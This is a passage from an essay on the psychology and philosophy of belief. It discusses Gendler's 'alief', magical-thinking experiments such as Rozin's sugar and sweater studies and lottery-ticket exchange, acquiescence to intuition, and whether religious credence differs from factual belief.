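Gendler's account predicts that reading an engineer's report on the Skywalk should make a visitor more confident in the floor without reducing her fear much. Crossing it fifty times should reduce her fear even if she was already certain it was safe, because Gendler holds that practice replaces old associations with new ones. If her fear came from doubt, the report should calm her about as much as it raised her confidence. But someone who explains her reaction by belief and fear, without alief, would also expect practice to work better than a report, since people get used to things that frighten them.

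To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to interfere with one part of the bundle. Suppose a drug removed visitors' anxiety without affecting their sight or balance. If seeing the drop causes fear and fear causes hesitation, they should stop hesitating. If seeing the drop also directly prepares them to retreat, some hesitation should remain. Any remaining hesitation would support a link between appearance and action that doesn't depend on fear, though it wouldn't prove that all three parts belong to one state.

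Experiments show at least that automatic reactions and considered views can change separately. Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2006) showed White Americans a stream of words and images that often paired Black people with positive items and White people with negative ones. The participants thought the study was about attention and didn't notice the pattern. Afterwards they no longer showed the usual bias on an implicit measure, even two days later, but their answers to questionnaires about race hadn't changed. Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack (2004) found the reverse when they got people to express a view they hadn't previously held. Participants who received little for doing so moved their stated attitudes towards that view, apparently to justify what they had said, but their scores on an implicit measure stayed the same.

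Together these results are good evidence that the two kinds of attitude respond to different influences. They are weaker evidence for alief, because neither experiment tested whether a feeling and a readiness to act changed along with the association. In Forscher and colleagues' meta-analysis, changing implicit scores also hardly changed behaviour.

Gendler relied on a different set of experiments, in which words seemed to change people's behaviour without their knowledge. In the best known, John Bargh and colleagues (1996) had people make sentences from words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", and found that they then walked more slowly to the lift. Gendler considered the general phenomenon proved beyond reasonable doubt. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the slower walking in 2012 when they timed people with infrared sensors, so her confidence now looks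 misplaced.

Automatic reactions can also be more accurate than considered judgments, which is a problem for Gendler's view that beliefs keep track of reality and aliefs don't. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people choose cards from four decks to win play money. Two decks pay well at first but lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) found that before players could report any difference between the decks, they began to sweat slightly when about to choose from the bad ones, and to favour the good ones. They typically had a hunch by about the 50th card and could explain it by about the 80th. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they knew more early on than Bechara's questions had revealed, though they often couldn't explain their preferences.

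If Bechara is right, the players' early reactions followed the evidence better than their answers did. Nagel suggests that Gendler could count these reactions as beliefs because they respond to evidence. But Gendler also takes a belief to be what a person would say when asked directly, and at that stage the players would have said they saw no difference between the decks.

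## People who act on superstitions they reject

Much of Gendler's evidence for alief came from the psychologist Paul Rozin, who for decades offered educated Americans harmless things and found that many didn't want them. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) borrowed two "laws" that anthropologists had used to describe magic in traditional cultures. According to the law of contagion, things that have touched continue to influence each other. According to the law of similarity, things that look alike share their properties, so damaging a picture of a person harms the person. Participants readily agreed that the things in front of them were harmless, but they often acted as if both laws were true.

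### Fudge, juice and sugar

In one experiment, participants ate a square of chocolate fudge and then saw two more pieces, one shaped like a muffin and the other like realistic dog faeces. Gendler reports that people were strikingly reluctant to eat the second, although they knew that both had the same ingredients. People also hesitated to drink juice after an experimenter had stirred a sterilised dead cockroach in it. When they threw darts at photographs, their aim was far worse for the faces of people they liked than for neutral faces. In *Ghosts, UFOs, and Magic* (2007), King, Burton and colleagues later used a picture of a baby and found that people's difficulty in hitting it depended on a combination of their mood and how much they relied on intuition.

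None of these reactions requires a false belief. Fudge that looks like faeces is unpleasant to eat even for someone who knows it is fudge, and throwing a dart at a picture of a friend's face may just feel disloyal.

The sugar experiment is harder to explain in this way. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a shop packet into two clean bottles, then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle they had labelled as cyanide. They lost nothing by choosing the other drink, so even a slight suspicion of poison could have justified that choice. But a participant who distrusted the packet or the experimenter should have distrusted both bottles equally, because she had decided which one got the cyanide label.

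*The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, a 1990 follow-up by Rozin, Maureen Markwith and Bonnie Ross, counts against the possibility that she faintly believed labels can change what is in a bottle. One label read "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with the word "not" also in front of a skull and crossbones. The experimenter stirred sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of fruit drink. People were still reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, though somewhat less than in the first study. Anyone who thought that labels come true should have considered that cup safe. It seems the word "cyanide" was enough to put people off. Rozin's team wrote that participants in the earlier study "knew this response was foolish, but felt the reluctance anyway".

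### Putting a price on the reluctance

If these reactions are only feelings, people may not pay much to avoid them. In *Head versus heart* (2007), Rozin, Grant and colleagues asked 152 people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia to imagine wearing a new, freshly laundered sweater alone in their room for three hours. In one version, a convicted murderer had worn the sweater for a day before it was washed. In the other, nobody had worn it, but the label had the words "convicted murderer" on it. Each person answered one of three kinds of question, and the table shows how many gave an answer that showed no magical thinking.

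| Question | No effect when a murderer had worn it | No effect when the label named a murderer |
|---|---|---|
| Would you rather wear this sweater or an ordinary one? | 13% | 15% |
| How pleasant would it be to wear? | 17% | 24% |
| How much would you pay not to wear it? | 66% | 69% |

Students showed the same pattern. Thirty-two of them answered both the rating and the money question about each sweater, two months apart. In 20 of the 64 pairs of answers, exactly one answer showed an effect, and in 19 of those it was the rating.

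Rozin and colleagues conclude that thinking about money makes people more rational. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that many people find the sweater slightly unpleasant but wouldn't spend a dollar to avoid it. In that case, neither their feelings nor their beliefs changed between the questions. All the choices were also hypothetical, so the study doesn't show what people would do with real sweaters and real money.

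Another part of the study suggests that fear of physical harm isn't the main cause. Students imagined renting a holiday flat that a stranger had rented two months earlier. When the stranger was a man dying of tuberculosis, 61% wanted no discount, compared with 38% when he was a convicted murderer. Someone guarding against a small risk of harm should worry more about the tuberculosis. These groups had only 36 and 29 students, though, so the difference may be due to chance.

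### Tempting fate

Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich studied the idea that it is bad luck to tempt fate. In their first experiment, described in PsyBlog's *Superstitious*, 62 Cornell students read about Jon, who has applied to Stanford and whose mother sends him a Stanford T-shirt. Some read that he wore the shirt while waiting for the decision, and others that he stuffed it in a drawer. Those who read that he wore it thought he was less likely to get in than the others did.

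Risen and Gilovich attribute this to two automatic processes. Bad outcomes attract attention, particularly when they would be humiliating, and things that come easily to mind seem more likely. If so, people should be more superstitious when they are too busy to think carefully. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Hutson, 2012) describes a test in which people judged how likely they were to be called on if they came to class without doing the reading. They thought it more likely when they had to count backwards by threes at the same time.

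Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. FORRT's *Why people are reluctant to tempt fate*, an entry in an index of replications, lists four attempts, of which three failed. The fourth, a large international project called Many Labs 2, found the basic effect at less than half its original size (0.18 standard deviations instead of 0.39). *Many Labs 5* (2020) used a procedure developed with Risen and Gilovich. It tested 754 people at four universities similar to Cornell and found neither the basic effect nor any increase when people were busy. Chance could explain the difference between its results and the original ones. Still, the original studies are now weak evidence that most people have the intuition, and weaker evidence that it is automatic.

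The experiments also measured only how likely people thought the bad outcomes were, not what they did about them. Hutson gives two examples of people acting on such intuitions. In a study at Tulane University, 48% of medical residents avoided the word "quiet" while on call, for fear of bringing on a busy shift. When Giora Keinan asked people questions such as whether a close relative had had lung cancer, half of them knocked on wood at least once. Both precautions take almost no effort, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how likely people think the bad luck is. Avoiding unlucky numbers can be just as hard to interpret, because a buyer who isn't superstitious may still reject a flat numbered 13 out of worry about selling it to someone who is.

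### Lottery tickets that people won't exchange

Lottery tickets make a better test because refusing to exchange one can cost money. In *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets* (1996), Bar-Hillel and Neter gave 61 engineering students in Haifa numbered tickets for a 50-shekel book voucher. They offered an expensive chocolate truffle to anyone who would exchange tickets with a classmate, and asked each student whether their own ticket was more likely to win than the others, less likely, or equally likely. Forty-nine students correctly said all the tickets had the same chance, but 27 of them refused to exchange.

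Some students may not have liked chocolate, so in later experiments Bar-Hillel and Neter offered cash. With a bonus of half a shekel, 38% of students exchanged their lottery tickets, and with a full shekel 49% did. Over 90% of another group exchanged a pen for an identical pen and a shekel, so suspicion or laziness alone doesn't explain why students kept their tickets. In a lottery that the experimenters decided by throwing dice, 28 of 29 students exchanged their ticket for one with the same number, but only 17 of 32 did so when the new ticket had a different number. People are therefore reluctant to give up a particular chance of winning rather than the ticket itself.

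Bar-Hillel and Neter thought the students were afraid they would regret exchanging their lottery tickets. Risen and Gilovich suspected that people also feel that an exchange affects the odds. In 2007 they reported four studies with 301 participants, who tended to judge that a ticket was more likely to win once its owner had given it away. According to Mind Hacks' *Why are people reluctant to exchange lottery tickets* (2008), this is because the exchange makes people imagine the old ticket winning.

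The answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Hutson reports that 90% of people said exchanging a ticket wouldn't make the old one more likely to win when they answered rationally, but 46% said it would when they answered from the gut. Improbable Research's *Lottery-ticket fate-tempting in Ithaca* (2010) quotes Risen and Gilovich as answering "Yes and no" when asked whether people really believe this. But a gut answer isn't quite a statement of belief, because a person can report a feeling without endorsing it.

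### Whether refusing is cheap insurance

A student who refuses to exchange may be acting consistently with her beliefs. She may think that exchanging is very unlikely to bring bad luck, but that refusing is an easy precaution. H. H. Price's pedestrians, who avoid ladders except when they are late for a train, seem to reason this way. Kuhn, in *The Powerful Role of Magical Beliefs in Our Everyday Thinking*, describes work by Eugene Subbotsky in which adults who say they don't believe in magic stop dismissing it when they could lose something by doing so. The same reasoning would explain their behavior, because a larger possible loss justifies a precaution against a smaller risk.

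We can check this explanation with the decision threshold, $c/L$. One of Bar-Hillel and Neter's classes had 40 students and a prize of 80 shekels, so each ticket was worth 2 shekels on average. Refusing cost a student the 1-shekel bonus. The worst that bad luck could do was to make the new ticket certain to lose, which would cost her the 2 shekels it was worth. Her threshold was therefore

$$p^* = \frac{c}{L} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

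Refusing made financial sense only if she thought an exchange was more likely than not to ruin her chances. Even with the half-shekel bonus, the threshold would be a probability of 1/4. The ticket is worth so little that a tiny degree of belief falls far short of justifying a refusal.

Regret can change this result. Suppose that seeing her old ticket win would feel as bad to her as losing 20 shekels. If luck is just chance, this will happen one time in 40, so the expected regret is half a shekel and she should take the bonus. But if exchanging made the old ticket certain to win, it would cost her 22 shekels: 20 in regret and 2 for the worthless new ticket. If $q$ is the probability she gives to this kind of bad luck, she should refuse when

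$$22q + 0.5(1-q) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{0.5}{21.5} \approx 0.023.$$

A 3% belief in bad luck would now be enough to justify refusing. Hutson cites the psychologists Dale Miller and Brian Taylor, who argue that taking expected regret into account is rational because regret is a real harm. If she would feel more than 40 shekels' worth of regret, she should refuse even if she doesn't believe in bad luck at all.

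But this calculation doesn't apply to the class of 40, because the experimenters removed every exchanged ticket from that lottery. A student who exchanged couldn't see her old ticket win, yet 57% refused. Bar-Hillel and Neter suggest that these students expected a vaguer regret, the thought that they might have won if they had kept the old ticket. A student who exchanged would lose 39 times out of 40, so even mild extra regret, worth just over a shekel, would outweigh the bonus.

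The evidence that people keep their lottery tickets to avoid regret is mixed. Students were most willing to exchange (74%) when the experimenters were going to announce publicly who had given up the winning ticket, which should have made regret worse. Neither their answers to a question about regret nor their answers about the odds predicted who would exchange. But *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets* (van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2011) found that more people exchanged when their ticket was in a sealed envelope. They could never learn that they had given up the winner, so they had less to regret. Bad luck, if it existed, would presumably affect a sealed ticket too, so this result supports regret over a belief in bad luck as the explanation.

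### Seeing an error and not correcting it

Psychologists often explain mistaken intuitions with *dual-process* theories, which divide thinking into a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one. In the standard version that Bago and De Neys (2017) describe, the fast process produces an answer and the slow process may then correct it. On this view, people make mistakes because the slow process didn't detect the error, so we would expect someone who notices an error to fix it.

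Risen (2016) argues in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* that noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps. A student offered a bonus to exchange her lottery ticket quickly feels that the old ticket will win if she gives it up. She then thinks about it and sees that this makes no sense. Finally, she either takes the bonus or follows the feeling and keeps her ticket. Risen calls the second response *acquiescence*, which means recognising that an intuition is wrong and following it anyway. In Gordon Pennycook's similar three-stage model of general reasoning, noticing a conflict makes people think harder but doesn't guarantee that they correct their first answer.

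Risen's model explains how someone can call a superstition silly and still act on it. She acquiesces, meaning that she takes a precaution even though she thinks it isn't worth the trouble. Under the insurance explanation, she takes it because she thinks it is worth the trouble.

### Direct tests of acquiescence

To show acquiescence, researchers must find people who have a false intuition, say it is false, and still follow it to their own disadvantage. Walco and Risen (2016) presented three experiments of this kind on a conference poster and published them with a fourth in 2017 as *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*.

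In the first experiment, people could win 3 dollars by drawing a red marble. One tray held 10 red marbles and 90 white ones, a 10% chance of winning, and the other held 1 red and 8 white, an 11% chance. The first tray often feels luckier because it has more red marbles. Some people chose it after saying that the second was the rational choice, but they did not do so reliably more often than people in a comparison group, whose first tray held 1 red marble and 9 white. Choosing the first tray cost people only about 3 cents on average.

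In the second experiment, people arranged three envelopes on a table, one of which contained 5 dollars, and wrote their name on the one they thought had the money. The experimenter then offered to exchange it for the other two. Exchanging raised the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, so refusing cost 1.67 dollars on average, about 50 times as much as choosing the wrong tray. Among people who said that two envelopes were more likely to win, those who had written their name on an envelope were more likely to settle for one than those who had just chosen between one envelope and two. A small doubt can't explain this, because keeping the envelope gives the better chance only if it is more than 50% likely to hold the money. Regret can, because anyone who would pay over 5 dollars to avoid having given away the winning envelope should keep theirs.

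The third experiment used blackjack, in which players try to get close to 21 without going over it. With a hand of 13 against a dealer's 4, most players feel that they should take another card, though the best play is to stand. Even players who said that standing was the rational choice took a card more often than in a comparison hand where the intuitive play was also the best one. Regret is a poor explanation, because people generally expect to regret an action that turns out badly more than a failure to act, which should have made players stand. Bar-Hillel and Neter note this pattern of regret from research on investors.

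In the last experiment, participants imagined coaching an American football team that could either punt, kicking the ball away to the other side, or try to keep possession by gaining another 4 yards. They saw figures showing that trying for the yards gave them the better chance of winning. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, 81 of the 205 people in the main group felt that punting was better but said that trying for the yards was the rational choice. More than half of those 81 chose to punt. Across the four experiments, between 30% and just over 50% of the people with a false intuition acquiesced.

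These results are good evidence that people don't always correct an error they can identify, but they are less clear about what people believed when they chose. Walco and Risen asked which option was best "based only on reason", and a participant could answer by repeating the figures she had just seen without being convinced that they applied. Walco suggests that acquiescence is more likely when people can tell themselves that this case is special. But someone who has convinced herself of this no longer thinks she is making a mistake. She has changed her mind between the question and the choice, so her words and actions may not conflict.

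In *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021) asked people for their first intuition, the rational answer and a final decision on each problem. In all four studies, some people returned to their intuition after giving the rational answer. How often this happened depended on the task and on how reflective people were. A fourth question, asking how likely they now thought each answer was to be right, would help show whether they had changed their minds.

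### Separating insurance from acquiescence

Making caution more expensive doesn't show whether people act from acquiescence or insurance, because both explanations predict that people will give up caution if it costs enough. Walco says that people follow an intuition when ignoring it seems worse than ignoring reason, so a large enough bonus for ignoring it should end acquiescence too. The fall in magical answers when Rozin and colleagues asked about money therefore fits either explanation.

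A better test would compare the smallest bonus each person would accept to exchange her ticket with the probability she states. Suppose a student in the class of 40 says there is a 5% chance that exchanging her ticket would make the new one worthless. That risk costs her 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 shekels, so if she keeps her ticket only as insurance against it, she should accept any larger bonus to exchange. If she turns down a whole shekel, her stated belief can't explain it. The experimenters would need to seal the tickets and remove the exchanged ones from the draw, so that she has as little as possible to regret.

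They could also multiply both the prize and the bonus by 100. The student would then be refusing 100 shekels to protect a ticket worth 200. Her threshold would still be 1/2, so someone buying insurance should make the same choice as before. Someone who was acquiescing would probably find 100 shekels much harder to turn down.

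## Religious belief in answers, in reasoning and in choices

Students who refused to exchange their lottery tickets, even though they said every ticket had the same chance, acted as if they believed something they denied. With religion, the more common question is whether people reason and act as if they believe what they profess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has said that people who say God is always watching do things they wouldn't do if their mothers were watching. They may not fully believe that God is watching, or they may expect God to be more understanding than their mothers.

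### A God who answers one prayer at a time

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) compared what university students said about God with how they understood stories about God. On a questionnaire, 17 of 18 students agreed that God knows everything, and 17 agreed that God can do several mental activities at once. Nobody said that God is in only one place at a time.

The students also listened to eight short recorded stories. In one, a boy traps his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere when the boy starts praying, but soon pushes one of the rocks aside. After each story, the students heard a list of statements and had about two seconds per statement to say whether it had been in the story. One statement was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't include this, and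 a God who can do many things at once wouldn't have needed to finish answering the other prayer first.

Of the 66 statements, 44 were about plain facts and 22 implied that God had human limits. The students were right about 86.2% of the plain facts but only 38.8% of the statements about God, which is worse than guessing. Students who did well on the plain facts did hardly any better than others on the statements about God (the correlation was .09), so the statements about God weren't simply harder.

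The correct answer to all 22 statements about God was "no", so anyone inclined to say "yes" would have done badly. To get round this weakness, Barrett and Keil asked 13 other students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. Half of the 52 new versions gave God a human limit that the original hadn't mentioned, as in "The noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds". Only two added anything to make God less human.

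The wording of the stories may still have contributed to the mistake. Saying that God helped the boy "before long" suggests a delay, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the author had a rather human God in mind. One student wrote that the story "suggests that God cannot listen to more than one prayer".

Barrett and Keil tested this objection by changing the main character. They told 15 students about Uncomp, an imaginary supercomputer with sensors all over the earth that could do many things at once. Fourteen got full marks in a quiz about it, but the group then correctly answered only 49.1% of the statements that gave Uncomp human limits. That is better than the 38.8% for God, but still low enough to suggest that much of the error doesn't depend on religion. Another 15 students did the original task after writing about their own idea of God, and were right 47.3% of the time.

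In another experiment, 81 students had the text in front of them and as much time as they wanted. The scores below are accuracy on statements about the main character divided by accuracy on the plain facts, so 1 would mean the character caused no extra mistakes.

| Main character | Score |
|---|---|
| Three invented beings, with their godlike powers described | .93 |
| God, after students had rated whether God has the same powers | .77 |
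| God, with no special instructions | .62 |
| God, whom students were to imagine as "radically different from a human" | .56 |
| Superman | .46 |

Readers scored high on the stories about the invented beings, which shows that they could avoid the mistake. Barrett and Keil argue that the students scored worse with God because they brought their own humanlike idea of God to the stories. They conclude that people have at least two concepts of God, one for theology and one for following a story. But readers also learned what the author had in mind from the descriptions of the invented beings, while rating God's powers only reminded them of their own views. A student who thinks God has no limits could still suppose that the author disagrees.

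It is also unclear how much the experiments show about belief. Many of the students were atheists or agnostics, whom Barrett and Keil had asked to answer as if God existed, and these students' results didn't obviously differ from those of believers. The mistakes are better evidence of how people picture God than of what religious people think is true.

### Credence and factual belief

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) thinks the word "belief" covers two different attitudes, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. One is *factual belief*, such as his belief that there are almonds in his cupboard, and the other is *religious credence*. They differ in how a person treats an idea, so two people could have different attitudes to the same claim. He argues that religious credence is closer to imagining something or accepting it for the sake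 of argument, although people also make it part of their identity and feel that acting on it is virtuous.

Van Leeuwen distinguishes factual beliefs from religious credences partly by where they guide behavior. Factual beliefs guide people in every setting, so an actor in the middle of a performance still keeps track of the trapdoor in the stage. Religious credences mostly guide people in religious settings. Van Leeuwen cites a study by Rita Astuti and Paul Harris, who asked Vezo people in Madagascar whether a dead person could still see or think. People said yes more often after hearing a story about a ritual than after a plain description of a corpse. He suggests that the Vezo factually believe the ancestor is a lifeless corpse and also have a religious credence that the ancestor can see.

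Van Leeuwen also cites experiments by Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan (2012) in which people reported less religious belief after doing analytic tasks or looking at a picture of Rodin's *The Thinker*. In 2017, Clinton Sanchez and colleagues repeated the picture experiment with more than 900 people and found no effect, so the original picture result no longer supports his argument.

Another difference is how much an idea affects the rest of a person's thinking. The anthropologist Scott Atran reported that the Itza' Maya say some humans turn into animals, yet don't worry that the meat they are eating might be a person. Van Leeuwen takes this to show that the idea has little influence on their factual beliefs. He interprets Barrett and Keil's results the same way, since the students said God was unlimited but this didn't guide how they imagined the stories.

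Factual beliefs tend to disappear when the evidence goes against them. Many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 and stopped expecting it when little happened, whereas doomsday cults often survive the failure of their predictions. Van Leeuwen adds that in one study of people leaving cults, a conflict of values triggered the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases, such as when a member decided the guru was immoral. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone who accepted a doctrine on the guru's word has good reason to doubt it after learning that the guru is dishonest.

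Van Leeuwen accepts that there are exceptions, such as a group in Papua New Guinea that performed rituals to bring back their ancestors and gave up when the ancestors didn't come. He replies that religious ideas open to refutation tend to die out, leaving those that resist evidence. Rituals with practical aims are a problem for this reply. Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in *Religious credence is not factual belief*, gives the example of rain dances, which people can see fail, but he thinks it is hard to judge how much such cases matter.

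### Difficult ideas and stubborn ones

In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that religious and factual beliefs are the same kind of attitude. He argues that beliefs about ordinary matters of fact also come and go with the context, and that religious beliefs often guide behaviour. In a summary of the argument, Levy (2017) explains the variation by *processing fluency*, how easily the mind handles an idea. A claim can be hard to reason with because it is hard to imagine, whether or not it is religious. For example, people who have studied evolution at college often don't apply it properly when they reason about nature.

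The Uncomp results fit Levy's explanation well. The students had no religious attitude to the computer and had just shown that they understood its description, yet some misremembered it as moving around. A mind that is everywhere at once is hard to picture, so they seem to have pictured something more like a person. Barrett and Keil's results therefore give little support to the second attitude that Van Leeuwen proposes, though he may still be right about religion.

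Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, objects that Levy's account doesn't fit much of the other research on religion. The paper's subtitle contrasts a physicist, who can find a theory hard to think about and still take it to be plainly true, with a playground, where children playing a game keep track of what is real. Researchers could test the two accounts with religious claims that are easy to imagine, such as that Jesus was born in Bethlehem. If Levy is right, believers should reason with these claims as readily as with equally simple historical facts.

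The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne replied to Van Leeuwen that religious people mostly do believe what they profess. They argued that people commonly ignore counterevidence to irrational beliefs of every kind, so ignoring it can't show that religious people have an attitude separate from belief. Van Leeuwen's main evidence about cults could therefore reflect either a different attitude or an ordinary belief held stubbornly. Mandelbaum raised a similar problem for alief.

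Van Leeuwen replied that ordinary religious people are neither "fakers", who don't believe what they profess, nor "fanatics", who treat all of it as plain fact, and that the single word "belief" can't describe them. Coyne (2015) complained in *I’m a philosopher! I haz a paper with Maarten Boudry* that this misstated what he and Boudry had claimed.

People's willingness to die for their religion seems to support Boudry and Coyne. Van Leeuwen draws the opposite conclusion. He says he would deny an ordinary fact, such as that leaves grow on plants, to save his life, so people who would rather die than deny a religious doctrine must have a different attitude to it. But the stakes also differ, because nobody expects punishment for denying that leaves grow on plants, while a martyr may expect to lose eternal life by renouncing God. Someone who took that loss to be a plain fact would have an excellent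 reason to choose death.

### When people say "think" and when they say "believe"

If people hold religious beliefs and factual beliefs with different attitudes, ordinary speakers may have noticed the difference. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann tested this in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), which covered the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu and used the nearest equivalents of "think" and "believe" in each local language. In the first study, 344 people chose one of the two words to complete sentences such as "John [thinks / believes] that Jesus Christ died for human sins". In the second, 388 people filled the gap with any words they liked. In all five countries, people used "believe" more for religious claims than for factual ones, such as the claim that Brazil is in South America.

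The third study, with 328 people, kept the claim the same and changed the story around it. Kerry refuses aspirin because her medical school teaches that water cures headaches and aspirin doesn't. Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness and medicine doesn't. Participants then chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They were more likely to choose "believe" after the religious story in every country except Ghana, where the difference was close to zero.

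Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that "believe" isn't just a way of expressing doubt, since people didn't use it more for obscure facts than for famous ones. They also didn't reserve it for other people's religions. The studies make a good case that speakers in several cultures mark a difference between religious and ordinary belief. The nature of that difference is less clear. It could be a separate attitude, the importance of a belief to someone's identity, or just a habit of using the word "believe" when talking about religion.

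In the aspirin story, Terry acts on her belief exactly as Kerry does, by refusing the aspirin every time. Speakers who say that she "believes" it therefore can't mean that it has no influence on what she does, which also counts against interpreting these results that way.

### Sundays and the call to prayer

Some religious conduct does seem to depend on the time. Malhotra (2010), in *(When) are religious people nicer?*, worked with an American company that runs online charity auctions. Bidders who were outbid received an email that either asked them to keep supporting the charity or challenged them to beat the competition. Malhotra later surveyed the bidders about their religious attendance. The final data excluded auctions for religious causes and covered 812 occasions when someone was outbid.

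On Sundays, people who regularly attended a place of worship bid again after 40% of the charity emails, compared with 11.8% for other people. On other days the figures were 25% and 27%. The emails about competition produced no such pattern, so regular worshippers weren't just freer to bid on Sundays. Malhotra concludes that religion makes people more charitable when it is on their minds.

But only 5.56% of bidders answered the survey, and the statistical evidence was modest (a one-sided p-value of .017). About half of the Sunday gap also comes from the other bidders responding to charity emails much less on Sundays than on the rest of the week, which thoughts of church can't easily explain.

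*Do churchgoers like Web porn?* (Baptist Standard, 2009) describes another Sunday pattern, from Benjamin Edelman's research on a large seller of online pornography. In that research, states with high church attendance bought about as many subscriptions as other states, but fewer of them on Sundays. These figures are for whole states, so they can't show whether churchgoers were the ones changing their behaviour.

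Duhaime (2015), in *Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?*, offered 63 shopkeepers in Marrakesh, Morocco, a choice between 20 dirhams (about 2 dollars) for themselves, 10 for themselves and 30 for charity, or nothing for themselves and 60 for charity. All 17 who chose while the call to prayer was audible gave the full 60 dirhams to charity, compared with 27 of the 46 who chose at other times. The effect seemed to fade quickly, since fewer than half of the 12 shopkeepers asked in the following 20 minutes did the same.

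Laboratory attempts to produce similar effects have had mixed results. In 2007 Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan found that people gave more money to strangers after unscrambling sentences with words such as "divine". Gomes and McCullough repeated the experiment in 2015 with more than 400 people and found no effect.

Even if the Sunday and call-to-prayer results are right, they don't show that people stop believing in God for the rest of the week. Reminders can change which of a person's beliefs influence a decision. A smoker may resolve to quit after each visit to the doctor, though he believes all year that smoking is dangerous. Van Leeuwen needs the stronger claim that religious beliefs respond to reminders in a way factual beliefs don't, and neither study compared the two.

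### Atheists who dare God to harm them

People without religious beliefs sometimes react as if they had them. Jarrett (2013), in *Atheists as stressed as believers when daring God to do bad things*, describes a Finnish experiment by Marjaana Lindeman and colleagues. The researchers measured how much people's fingers sweated as they read statements aloud. Some statements dared God to do terrible things, such as murder the speaker's parents. Others were offensive but didn't mention God, and some were about neutral subjects such as the weather.

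The 16 atheists said they found daring God to do horrible things less unpleasant than the 13 religious people did. Both groups sweated more during the dares than during the neutral statements, and the amount didn't depend on how religious they were. In a second study, 19 atheists sweated more when daring God to make them die of cancer than when just wishing to die of it, so the thought of a horrible outcome wasn't the only cause.

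The experiment doesn't show that these atheists secretly believe in God. It tested so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. Jarrett suggests that the atheists may have been thinking of religious friends or relatives, or may have disliked speaking as if God were real. Daring someone to kill you is also more aggressive than wishing to die. Lindeman's team could have checked for this by asking people to dare Zeus to do the same things. If the atheists had sweated as much when daring Zeus, their reaction would have little to do with a belief they had rejected.

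In Gendler's terms, the atheists may have had an alief that God was dangerous while believing that there was no God. The believers were no more likely than the atheists to refuse to read the dares or to take them back afterwards. Either they thought God was unlikely to do what they asked, or the request didn't seem quite real to them, but we can't tell which from how much they sweated.

### Money before and after the end of the world

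It is usually hard to work out what someone should do if they believe in God, but it is easier if they believe a prediction with a date. Harold Camping, who ran the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, predicted that God would take the faithful to heaven on 21 May 2011. Anyone sure of this had no use for money that would arrive after that date.

Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered Camping's followers real money, either 5 dollars straight away or a larger sum, up to 500 dollars, four weeks later. The later payment would come after the date on which they expected Christ to return. The researchers made the same offer to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but hadn't set a date. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the 5 dollars, however large the later payment was, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modestly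 larger sum. Only a few dozen people took part, but the difference between the groups was very large.

We can work out how confident a follower had to be for this to make sense. Suppose that ordinary impatience and doubts about getting paid make a dollar in four weeks worth 70 cents today. If $p$ is the probability she gives to Camping's prediction, she should turn down the 500 dollars only when

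$$0.7 \times 500 \times (1-p) < 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.986.$$

If she thought there was even a 5% chance of being on earth in June, the later payment would have been worth 17.50 dollars to her, and she should have waited. Impatience alone probably doesn't explain her choice, because she would have to value 500 dollars in four weeks at less than 5 dollars today. The Adventists' choices suggest that they trusted the researchers to pay, and that people don't usually discount money that steeply.

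Some followers may have had private doubts and taken the 5 dollars to show loyalty. A follower who gave the prediction an 80% chance would have given up a payment worth 70 dollars to her by doing so. She might still have done it if she thought that betting against the prediction would displease God and lose her a place in heaven. Augenblick and colleagues used this reasoning in their model of faith. It comes from Pascal's wager, in which a reward as great as heaven can justify acting on a small probability. Her choice would then be weaker evidence that she believed the date, but she would still be giving up money because of what she believed about God.

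These choices are hard to reconcile with any general claim that religious belief doesn't guide action. The followers said that the world was about to end, and they gave up a hundred times as much money as they received, as a real believer would. Taking 5 dollars from a researcher isn't a ritual, but Van Leeuwen could say that the offer reminded them of the prophecy and put them in a religious frame of mind. To rule that out, researchers would need to look at routine decisions that nobody had linked to the prophecy, such as whether followers renewed their car insurance that spring.

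Van Leeuwen's own theory is less general. He says that factual belief and religious credence are the two most common patterns and that mixed cases exist, including among extremists. Camping's followers could be a mixed case, because their belief guided their finances but might still survive the failure of the prophecy. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that he gives no systematic evidence of how many religious people treat their doctrines as a kind of make-believe and how many simply take them to be true. Data from a few dozen members of an unusual group can't establish those proportions either.

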